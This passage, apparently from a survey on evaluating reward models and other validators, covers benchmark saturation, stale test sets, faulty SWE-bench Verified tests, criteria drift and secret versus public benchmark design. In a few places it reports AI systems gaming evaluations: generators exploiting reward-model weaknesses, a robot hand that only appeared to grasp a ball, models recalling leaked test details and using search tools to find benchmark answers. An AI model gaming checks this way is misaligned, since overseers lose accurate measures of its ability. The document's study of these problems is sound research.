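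The reward model in the last row of the table, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest suite score of the 17 and picked the best responses in the best-of-16 test. Yet the generator trained with it barely improved, and finished about level with one trained on reversed preferences. Two other Llama-based reward models did little better. Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model, so the mismatch arose from differences in their later training. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did worse than the nine, at 57.0 and 58.5, apparently because their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning.

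Other suites, including RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, also failed to predict these losses. The researchers repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original generator, and the gap remained. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own generator's family, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

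We can learn little from these runs about how far quality falls once a generator is overoptimised, because Malik and colleagues reported the best result for each reward model at any point in training, over several settings. A generator that peaked early and then collapsed would have the same reported result as one that stayed at that peak.

### Two other comparisons

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. They trained ten reward models from one base model, reversing a different share of the training preferences for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench items with how much optimising against the proxy raised the gold score, as a fraction of the gain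 from optimising against the gold model directly.

The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results, which weakens the earlier suggestion that equally accurate proxies are equally robust. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent pairs would.

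The most useful test items also differed between the two methods. For best-of-N selection, accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones predicted results best. For reinforcement learning, the best predictor was accuracy at telling the best available responses from middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes a generator further, so the validator has to distinguish good responses from very good ones. A suite full of obvious mistakes would not test that. They also found that more responses per prompt gave better predictions for the same annotation budget, which supports RewardBench 2's use of four.

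Unlike those two studies, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, had people judge the trained generators. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model chose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and its version of the generator was trained on those choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the results. Five of the nine versions scored higher than the original model, and four scored slightly lower, within the margin of error.

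Accuracy on human preferences predicted these results better than the other measures did, and a reward model's accuracy in its worst category predicted them better than its average accuracy, with a correlation that reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a generator can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. This fits the acceptance example. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. The 0.80 is also the highest value from many combinations of measures and categories, so it may be partly luck.

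Their published scores show the risk of relying on one accuracy figure. An entry named NaiveVerbosityModel, evidently a rule that prefers longer responses, agreed with people on 59.8% of pairs from hard prompts, while the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B agreed on 59.1%. Yet the generator trained with OffsetBias scored 1,200 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1,178 for the original generator.

General suites can also leave out a whole kind of quality, such as how well a response fits a particular user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets the user's needs. No reward model they tested scored above 75.94% in any of the three subject areas. They report that scores on their suite predict the results of best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning better than scores on earlier suites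 for personal preferences do. They judged those results by the users' personal criteria too, so this doesn't show that the suite would predict general quality better.

### Testing validators on optimised outputs

If ordinary outputs don't reveal the errors that matter, a suite's owner could test each validator on outputs from a generator optimised against that validator. One way to do this is Wang's suggestion to train the same generator with every reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* calls a full training run the gold-standard test but "prohibitively expensive". Best-of-N selection is a cheaper alternative because it requires no training.

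1. Sample a large pool of responses to each prompt from one generator.
2. Let the validator pick its favourite from random subsets of increasing size, such as 4, 64 and 1,024.
3. Get independent verdicts on the picks.
4. Report how many picks are correct at each size, and where the number stops rising.

A validator that misses a rare but attractive kind of error would do well when choosing among 4 candidates and badly when choosing among 1,024. All validators can share the same pool of candidates, so the main expense is the verdicts on the responses they pick. With 500 prompts and three pool sizes, each validator needs up to 1,500 verdicts, nearly as many as RewardBench 2 has items. Testing 113 validators could take 169,500 verdicts, but different validators would often pick the same response, which needs only one verdict.

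Testing validators on problems with checkable answers takes much less work. Preference Proxy Evaluations includes 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and the correct verdict on every response is known. Anyone can therefore test a new validator on best-of-32 selection without further grading. But selecting the best of 32 responses produces a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats from the generator's usual output, and checkable answers are least common in the areas where developers most need reward models.

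Human verdicts on optimised outputs may also be less reliable than those on ordinary ones, because optimisation favours outputs that look right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball. If the same appearance misled both the graders and the validator, the graders would mark the validator's mistakes as correct.

The harder problem is that the result depends on the training setup. In the Tulu runs, the reward model that did best under best-of-16 selection was almost useless for reinforcement learning, and a Llama generator might have reversed the order. Using responses from the right generator before it is optimised isn't enough either. When Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with ones from the model they were about to optimise, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N selection and rose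 from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. This experiment doesn't test the proposal itself, because the responses came from the model before it was optimised.

The dependence on setup is not a problem for a developer about to train a particular generator, who needs results only for that setup. Regular human checks on a sample of outputs during training would show whether quality was still rising with the validator's score. The developer could also use some of those verdicts to retrain the validator and keep the rest for testing. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into $k$ stages with a new reward model at each would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score.

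In a public ranking, however, results from one generator and one method would favour reward models that happened to suit them, and developers would soon start to choose reward models for that fit. If the suite's owner has the resources to test on optimised outputs, they should use at least two families of generators and publish the results separately from the main score. Otherwise, they could still add pairs of strong responses and report each validator's score in its worst domain alongside its average.

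## Four ways a reference suite goes stale

A suite that measured validators well when it was released may measure them badly three years later, even if nobody has gamed it, because its items stay the same while validators, generators and people's expectations change. This loss of validity is staleness, and it has four forms.

A 2023 suite for testing language models that judge programming advice could go stale in four ways. It is saturated if the five best judges all score between 95% and 96%, too close to tell which is best. Its outputs are outdated if they came from chatbots that often invented function names, while current chatbots make subtler mistakes. A verdict is outdated if it approves an answer that uses a function since removed from the language. (Other verdicts were wrong from the start, but they do little harm until validators become good enough.) Finally, the criteria have changed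 if the suite's owner used to prefer long explanations and now prefers short ones.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly taken from the evaluation reports of large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only one, RewardBench, tests validators. The rest test generators, so the general results are only indirect evidence about validator suites.

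For each benchmark, the researchers compared the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the amount of noise to be expected from a test with $n$ items:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

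By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the "very high" group. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant on its own. But in a model that included many properties at once, age and test size had the most consistent effects, with older and smaller benchmarks more saturated. Citation counts made no clear difference once age was taken into account, and neither did whether answers were multiple-choice or free-form. Keeping a benchmark private made no clear difference either, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

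The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because $n$ appears in the formula. Two benchmarks with identical top scores get different values if one has more items. Some of the association would therefore appear even if larger tests did not make models' scores easier to distinguish.

### What the label "saturated" depends on

The usual formula for the standard error divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate the results. As a result, 3,000 items count as only about 55.

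Take a suite of 3,000 items, about as many as RewardBench has, on which the best validator scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%. With the discount, the standard error is 4.5 points. The gap of 2 points is 0.44 standard errors, and the index is

$$S = e^{-0.44^2} \approx 0.82$$

so the suite is highly saturated. Without the discount, the standard error is 0.61 points, the gap is 3.3 standard errors and the index is about 0.00002. The same scores now put the suite in the least saturated group.

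| Items | Index with the discount | Index without it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

*Saturation index for a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%.*

The example is typical. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five groups, and when they removed the discount, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same group. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, but poor for judging whether a particular benchmark is finished. A different discount would also have changed the count of 29 out of 60.

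To find out whether a suite can still separate two validators, its owner should look at the items on which they disagree. In the example, the better validator leads by 60 items. This could happen if the two disagreed on 100 items and the better one was right on 80 of them. Such a split would be very unlikely to arise by chance, just like 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The index can't take this into account because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items.

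The discount still has some justification. Leaderboard scores vary for reasons that the usual standard error leaves out, such as differences in prompts and scoring procedures, so a gap of 3.3 standard errors may be less reliable than it looks. But the study doesn't show that the square root is the right allowance for this.

The index also measures only how close the top scores are to each other, which is half of the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are indistinguishable *and* close to the ceiling. If they are indistinguishable at a lower level, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again. LiveBench, a general benchmark that its owners update regularly, had an index of 0.99 although its top scores were about 79%.

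### When saturation is success

Saturation distorts comparisons between validators, though it doesn't make any single validator's score wrong. The suite has no items hard enough to show the best validator's lead, so weaker ones look closer to it than they are. A developer may then choose the cheapest of five validators with nearly equal scores and find out later that it fails on hard cases.

Saturation can also be good news. Suppose a suite tests whether safety classifiers recognise plain requests for bomb-making instructions, and every leading classifier now catches 99% of them. If the classifiers do equally well on such requests in real use, they have mastered the task. The suite can no longer rank them, but its owner can still use it to check that later versions of the classifiers don't get worse.

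The scores alone don't show whether this has happened. Qwen3Guard-8B scored high on public prompts but did worse on Young's new ones, so its high score didn't prove mastery. An owner could test the leading validators on fresh items of the same kind, then on harder ones. The owner could also read the few items that the best validators still fail. If most of those items have wrong verdicts, the suite has little left to measure.

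### Detectors and newer fakes

Deepfake detectors provide some of the clearest evidence on outdated outputs. These validators judge whether a recording or picture is real or generated. Researchers test them on labeled collections of real and fake media, and many of these collections contain fakes made with techniques no longer in use.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of the material came from social media or from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media. The researchers ran nine openly available detectors, three for each type of media, on the new collection and on the test sets from the detectors' original publications.

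Chandra and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The nine detectors averaged 0.96 on the old test sets and 0.53 on the new one. They reported average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The scores in their table match the audio and image figures but imply a fall of about 41% for video.

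The video detector GenConViT caught 99% of the fakes in the old test sets but only 50% in the new ones. The audio detector P3 rose from 96% to 100%, but only because it classed every new clip as fake, when only 36% of them were.

How much harm a fall like GenConViT's does depends on how common fakes are. The share of fakes that a detector catches is its specificity. (Research on detectors calls this sensitivity or recall, because it counts a fake as the positive case.) If $\pi$ is the proportion of fakes, $c$ the detector's specificity and $f$ the share of genuine clips that it flags by mistake, the share of wrong verdicts is

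$$\pi(1-c) + (1-\pi)f$$

With GenConViT's two catch rates and an invented false-alarm rate of 5%, the results are as follows.

| | Detector catches 99% of fakes | Detector catches 50% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of clips are fake | 4.6% wrong | 9.5% wrong |
| 50% of clips are fake | 3.0% wrong | 27.5% wrong |

The increase in fakes alone slightly lowers the error rate, because the detector is better at fakes than at genuine clips. The drop in the catch rate alone roughly doubles the errors. Together, the two changes multiply the errors by six. A journalist who relied on the detector would notice the effect most in the clips it passed as genuine. About one in 850 of these is fake in the top left case, and more than one in three in the bottom right case.

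Both changes are likely to happen at the same time, since better generators make fakes harder to catch and attract more users. A suite from before the changes would still show an error rate of 3 to 5%.

### How much of the fall is age?

Differences other than age between the old and new collections must account for part of the fall. Chandra and colleagues did not set out to isolate the effect of age. People usually submitted media because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so the new collection has more hard cases than a random sample of fakes from 2024 would. It also includes 52 languages, and some of the audio is silent or has background music. Silence and music are not new, but even after the detectors had further training, their accuracy was 35% lower on silent clips and 18% lower on clips with music.

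A comparison using two of the video detectors comes closer to measuring the effect of age. They were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos in the same collection. After the researchers trained the detectors on part of the new material, the difference shrank to 5.4%. Unfamiliar generators evidently caused much of the difference, which an older test set could not have revealed.

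The best commercial detectors did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure is probably too high. When the labellers couldn't trace a clip to its source, they marked it as fake only if it contained audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so some of the reference verdicts depended on detectors like the ones under test.

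Chandra and colleagues warn that their collection will become outdated too. It is now two years old, so a good score on it shows only that a detector can recognise fakes from 2024.

### New suites with old outputs

A recent suite can contain outputs from a much older model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small language-model judges on 300 responses written by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100 and agreed closely with one another. The judges' scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were on average 23 and 9.5 points higher.

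Here outdated outputs may make the judges look worse than they are. Current generators seldom write as badly as GPT-2, so being too lenient towards such writing may cause little trouble in use. The judges may also have other weaknesses that GPT-2's responses can't reveal. More often, outdated outputs make a validator look better than it is, because its developers have had time to train it on the mistakes in them.

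Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a RAND Corporation tool that automatically builds tests for judges by altering existing responses. It reverses a response's correctness, which should change a reliable judge's verdict, or it rewords the response, changes its length or adds blank lines, which should not. None of the four judges they tried was reliable on all four benchmarks. Most of the responses came from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were newer and much stronger.

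The samples were small, with 10 to 16 cases from each benchmark. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 (which stood in for Sonnet) recognised 11 of 16 transcripts in which an agent's behaviour had become worse, and the other three judges each recognised 14. A difference of three transcripts is weak evidence about which judge is better.

Neither experiment measured how much accuracy a judge loses when a newer generator replaces an older one. To measure this, a researcher would have to give both generators the same prompts, have the same people grade all the responses, and compare the judge's error rates on the two sets. The result would matter because Fiedler found that assuming a judge has the same error rates for every generator can favour the wrong generator. A suite's owner could also use it to decide how soon to replace the outputs.

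### Code tests that reject correct programs

A reference verdict can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for programming agents. Here the agents are the generators, and the validator is a set of code tests that checks whether each agent has solved a problem.

The problems come from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects. An agent sees the report and the code, and writes a fix. It never sees the tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. Many tests in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, could reject other correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

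OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one bug report is a request for a diagram tool to take account of type hints in Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the report, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

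In another 26 problems, the tests were too broad. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three. Agents often fixed the fault described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had other kinds of flaws.

OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't pick could contain more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, separately estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were invalid, and noted that the lower end would fit a looser standard. Some of the difference may come from what each group counted as a fault. Epoch AI also pointed out that a fix can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs. Scores overstate agents' ability when tests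 have gaps like this, and understate it when tests are too strict.

### Why old errors begin to matter

The benchmark had the same faulty tests in 2024, when it was useful, but agents have since improved. An agent that solved half of the 500 problems would fail 250, and the 82 problems with faulty tests could account for at most a third of those failures. By February 2026 the best agents solved 80.9%, leaving about 95 failures, of which up to 82 could be due to faulty tests. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best agents.

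Agents can get past that limit by using leaked information about what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty problems, they account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. Leakage helps most on items with bad verdicts, because a good answer to those isn't enough to pass.

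The same thing would happen in a reference suite whose verdicts came from such tests. Suppose the suite contains 1,000 fixes for testing code judges, and the tests wrongly rejected 60 of them. A judge that is always right would score 94%, but one that has learned to wrongly reject the same kinds of fixes could score higher while giving worse verdicts.

Some verdicts have gone wrong since the benchmark appeared. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 16 problems that Epoch leaves out because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some tests need network access, and some projects no longer work with their listed software versions, so a correct fix can fail. The benchmark's developers have repaired many of these problems, which shows that even a suite with automatic verdicts needs maintenance.

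OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later reviewed SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they were taken from real software projects. A newer suite built the same way is likely to have the same kinds of error, and its owner can't assume they are rarer just because the items are new.

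### Criteria that change during grading

A verdict can also go stale because the person who gave it has since changed their standards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. The verdict was right by that person's earlier standards, whereas in the cases described so far there was a right answer and the verdict missed it.

They observed it while trying out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build validators for their own applications. A language model suggests criteria, such as a maximum length, and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a language-model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

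Nine professional developers of language-model applications each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe them in a sentence. The prompt also said not to extract hashtags. Participants could change the task, and three edited the prompt.

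Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they decided to accept outputs if most of the entries were proper nouns.

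Two participants wrote roughly the same criterion about hashtags but applied it differently. Given a tweet containing "#Nike", one didn't want "Nike" in the output at all, while the other accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so its results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant had worked out what the rule should mean only after grading several outputs.

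Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22 because people need criteria before they can grade outputs, but discover their criteria by grading. Writing a detailed rubric in advance helps only with the cases its author can foresee. One participant twice marked an output as bad despite thinking it was acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier marks. A suite made from such marks would look consistent but would partly record opinions the grader no longer held.

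When a criterion changes but the suite's verdicts don't, scores are too high for validators that follow the old criterion and too low for those that follow the new one. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns, 25 contain mostly proper nouns, and 15 contain few. Then 60 are acceptable under the strict criterion and 85 under the relaxed one. If the suite still has the strict verdicts, a validator that applies the relaxed criterion perfectly scores 75%. One that applies the strict criterion scores 100%, although its owner would now disagree with a quarter of its verdicts. Correcting errors in the suite wouldn't help, because its verdicts were correct under the old criterion.

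### Do criteria ever settle?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more practice, beyond the 40 minutes, would have settled the participants' criteria. The participants had adapted their criteria to the model's outputs, so a different model or prompt could lead to further changes. The researchers compare this to a court of law, where standards continue to develop as new cases come in.

Their argument is plausible, but the study shows only that people revise their criteria in the first few dozen judgements. It can't show what happens over months. The nine participants each worked alone on an unfamiliar task and didn't have to agree on a rubric with colleagues. The owner of a public suite usually has a written rubric, several graders and a trial round, when much of this early drift can happen before anyone records a final verdict.

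Slower changes are harder to avoid. A rubric from 2023 may not cover an agent that deletes a file without asking, because the chatbots of that year only wrote text. One participant asked about an application already in use, "How do I maintain my evals over time?" An owner can at least detect such changes by mixing old items with new ones and having graders rejudge the old items without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the graders disagree with the old verdicts more often than with each other, either the facts or the criteria have changed, and talking to the graders should show which.

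## Who holds the items and who runs the test

The owner of a reference suite has to decide who may see its items and verdicts, and who may run the test. These decisions are separate, and all four combinations of secret or public items with an inside or outside tester exist. For example, a developer can test its own validators on a suite it keeps secret, and an outsider can run a public suite that every developer has studied. The best-known case of secret items with an outside tester is the testing of face recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

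| | The developer runs the test | An outsider runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public items | Skywork scored its 2025 reward models on seven public suites | Wang ran some of the same models on JudgeBench |
| Secret items | Skywork tested one reward model on a private set of human preferences | NIST tests face recognition software on photographs that developers never see |

Keeping the items secret makes it harder to train on them, but a developer with its own secret suite can still test forty versions of its validator and publish only the best result. An outside tester can prevent this by counting the attempts and publishing every score, but can't stop anyone from training on public items.

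Outsiders can have interests of their own, too, as Wang did when he tested a competitor's models.

### Private items, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and making its design public. The design consists of a statement of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does. They write about benchmarks for generators, but the division also works for validators.

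In a suite like RewardBench 2, the content would include the prompts, responses and reference verdicts, while the design would include the choice of domains and the evidence that suite scores predict best-of-16 results. An owner could publish the whole design without revealing any items.

A public design matters because an owner's choice of items can decide which model wins. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the owner keeps only tasks that the first solves and the second fails, the first looks far better. The paper similarly criticises Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions, because its organisers kept questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five models at a disadvantage against any newcomer. If the selection rule were secret, outsiders could not allow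 for this.

The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count them as content, and they argue from the example of Chatbot Arena that developers will be drawn to aim at a known formula for combining results. Elsewhere they list scoring criteria among the things an owner should disclose. Disclosure seems better for validators, because a developer choosing a reward model needs to know, for example, how heavily RewardBench 2 weights instruction following. Other developers who know the weights may work mainly on instruction following, but if the items were secret, they would still have to get better at it to score well.

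### What incentive theory supports

Truong and colleagues argue for secrecy using economic models in which one party sets the rules for a reward and another decides how to respond. Here the suite's owner sets the rules and the developer responds.

In one of these models, from a 2020 paper by Braverman and Garg, people can spend effort or money to change their characteristics and get a better result from a classifier. The classifier's efficiency is its accuracy minus what people spend, and it reaches its maximum only if the verdicts are partly random. A suite that draws a fresh set of hidden items for each test is also partly random, since the same validator submitted twice may get two different scores.

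A second model, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), concerns secret weights. Suppose a suite covers factuality and safety, and the owner announces that one of them will count for 80% of the score and the other for 20%, with a coin flip to decide which. A developer has ten weeks, and each week of work on a domain adds one point there. Ten weeks on factuality would add either 8 or 2 points to the score, depending on the coin. Five weeks on each would add 5 points either way. Both plans add 5 points on average, so a developer who dislikes risk will divide the time. If the owner had announced that factuality would count for 80%, the developer would have spent all ten weeks on it.

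The result in this example depends heavily on its assumptions, since a developer who doesn't mind risk has no reason to divide the time. Ederer and colleagues prove that secret weights can beat the best open scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the owner which domain it can improve more easily.

Hiding a rule also differs from leaving it undecided. If an owner sets the pass mark for a safety grade and hides it, developers will try to guess it. The owner could instead leave the mark unset and say so. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) show that leaving some terms open can be better when the owner can't verify everything that matters.

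Secrecy can also backfire. In a 2021 model by Ghalme and colleagues, a hidden classifier can be less accurate than an open one if its owner doesn't know what people believe about it. In a 2022 model by Bechavod and colleagues, people pool their results to work out the hidden rule, and groups with better information gain more. Several developers could do the same with a fixed secret suite by comparing scores, which would put a small developer with no one to compare with at a disadvantage.

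These theorems are about people such as loan applicants and employees, and Truong and colleagues apply them to benchmarks by analogy. The theorems do support keeping developers somewhat uncertain about the test. In practice, secrecy helps if developers would otherwise memorise items. But if they would study their failures and fix them, secrecy takes away useful information, and the owner has to supply it in some other way, such as detailed scores by domain.

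### The SAT and SEAL

The proposal is modeled on the SAT, an admissions test for American colleges. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential and has supervisors watch the candidates. It also publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different groups. Readers can use these to judge the test without seeing the confidential questions.

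SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, is closer in subject to validator suites, but its design is less ideal. Experts write the test sets. Scale publishes its general method but not the items, so researchers can't repeat the results or examine a model's errors. Scale also sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data and the tests may share task patterns, which would give those companies an advantage even if no item leaked.

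The danger would be greater for a suite of preferences. If the same annotators produced a company's training pairs and its secret test items, a reward model trained on the pairs could learn the annotators' habits, such as a liking for bulleted lists. A search for copied text would not detect this. The company could use separate annotators for the suite and publish scores for customers and non-customers side by side.

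Some researchers prefer to make everything public. HELM, a Stanford project, publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring programs, so anyone can check its results, though developers can also train on its questions. OpenAI Evals, launched in 2023, invited the public to contribute tests and offered early access to GPT-4 for good ones, in the hope that a large and growing collection would be hard to overfit. But contributors write about what interests them, so some areas get many tests and others few.

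### How NIST keeps its photographs secret

NIST's face recognition tests are the longest-running example of an outside tester using secret items. The software they test isn't a validator, because it compares photographs rather than judging another system's output. But its basic task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and like a validator, it can wrongly accept or wrongly reject.

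The tests used to be called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST has since split them into one programme for recognising people and another for other kinds of image analysis, and it states that the rules for taking part have not changed. Those rules appear in two older documents, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) and NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which together describe this procedure. The second document covers tests in which the software searches a large collection of faces.

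1. The developer signs the agreement and sends NIST its compiled software in encrypted form. Anonymous entries are not allowed.
2. NIST runs the software on a few sample images and checks that the output matches what the developer got on its own computers.
3. NIST measures the software's speed, then runs it on the hidden photographs. The software may not learn from them or use anything except the computer's main memory.
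4. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for that developer, deletes its reports and may disclose the violation. Developers also can't test privately and choose which results to publish. They can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the software, and after that NIST publishes all the results it obtains. A limit of one submission every four months slows tuning to the hidden photographs.

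Much of the design is public. Grother and colleagues tell developers which types of image to expect, that the subjects range in age from a few months to at least 90 years, and that the eyes in police mugshots will be 40 to 300 pixels apart. They refuse to supply training images, partly because customers use such software without retraining it.

The arrangement has two weak points that a validator suite would share. The software a developer submits may differ from the version it sells, so a good result may not apply to the product. The tests also depend on one agency. Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reports that NIST suspended the tests and stopped processing submissions during the US government shutdown of 2025. The tests have since resumed, and Biometric Update's *Biometric testing* mentions a new report dated 1 September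 2026.

NIST is now extending the approach to other kinds of AI. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which a data provider submits an unreleased dataset and a task, and NIST tests other people's models on them. NIST (2026) presents itself as a neutral third party and promises a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

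None of these tasks tests a validator, but the format would suit one that did. The owner of a secret suite could act as data provider and leave the testing to NIST. NIST might not accept the suite, since it is taking very few new tests in the first phase and will choose them by how useful and easy to add they are. NIST's *FAQs* also warn that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data, so a good result would have limited meaning.

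### What the provider of a model can see

NIST can keep its photographs secret because developers give NIST their software to run. But many language-model judges are available only through their provider's interface (API), so testing one means sending the items to the provider's computers. For an item with two responses, the request contains the prompt, both responses and the grading instructions. As Truong and colleagues point out, the provider could log every request and later train on the logs, by accident or on purpose.

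A logged request reveals less than a published item because the tester keeps the reference verdict. Skywork's experience suggests that leaked prompts alone may not raise a score. But a provider could pay people to judge the logged pairs, and their verdicts would mostly match the suite's on items with a clear right answer.

A contract can forbid the provider to keep the requests, but the tester will find it hard to check whether the provider complies. SEAL is stricter and blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API. Under this rule, each test uses up items for the provider that receives them. An owner with 2,000 items who sends 500 new ones at a time can give a provider four clean tests, after which the provider may have seen every item.

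It is safer for the provider to install the judge on computers that the tester controls and that have no outside connection, but the provider then has to trust the tester with a valuable model. In its agreement, NIST promises to protect submitted software as confidential business information and to use it only for the agreed test. Open-weight reward models avoid this problem because the tester can download them and run them locally.

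An internet connection can also let a model look up answers during a test. NIST describes a case in which Scale AI caught models doing this with search tools on benchmark questions. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The models were generators, but a language-model judge with a search tool could find a public suite's verdicts in the same way. This would inflate its score even if no item had been in its training data, so a tester should switch off such tools or record what the judge looks up.

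### Do private benchmarks last longer?

The main evidence against secrecy comes from the study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues. They expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones but found no meaningful difference. They conclude that owners shouldn't rely on a private test set alone to protect against saturation in the long term.

The comparison was between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones. Of the 60, 29 were highly saturated. If secrecy made no difference at all, the probability that all four private benchmarks would escape high saturation by luck is

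$$\frac{31 \times 30 \times 29 \times 28}{60 \times 59 \times 58 \times 57} \approx 0.065$$

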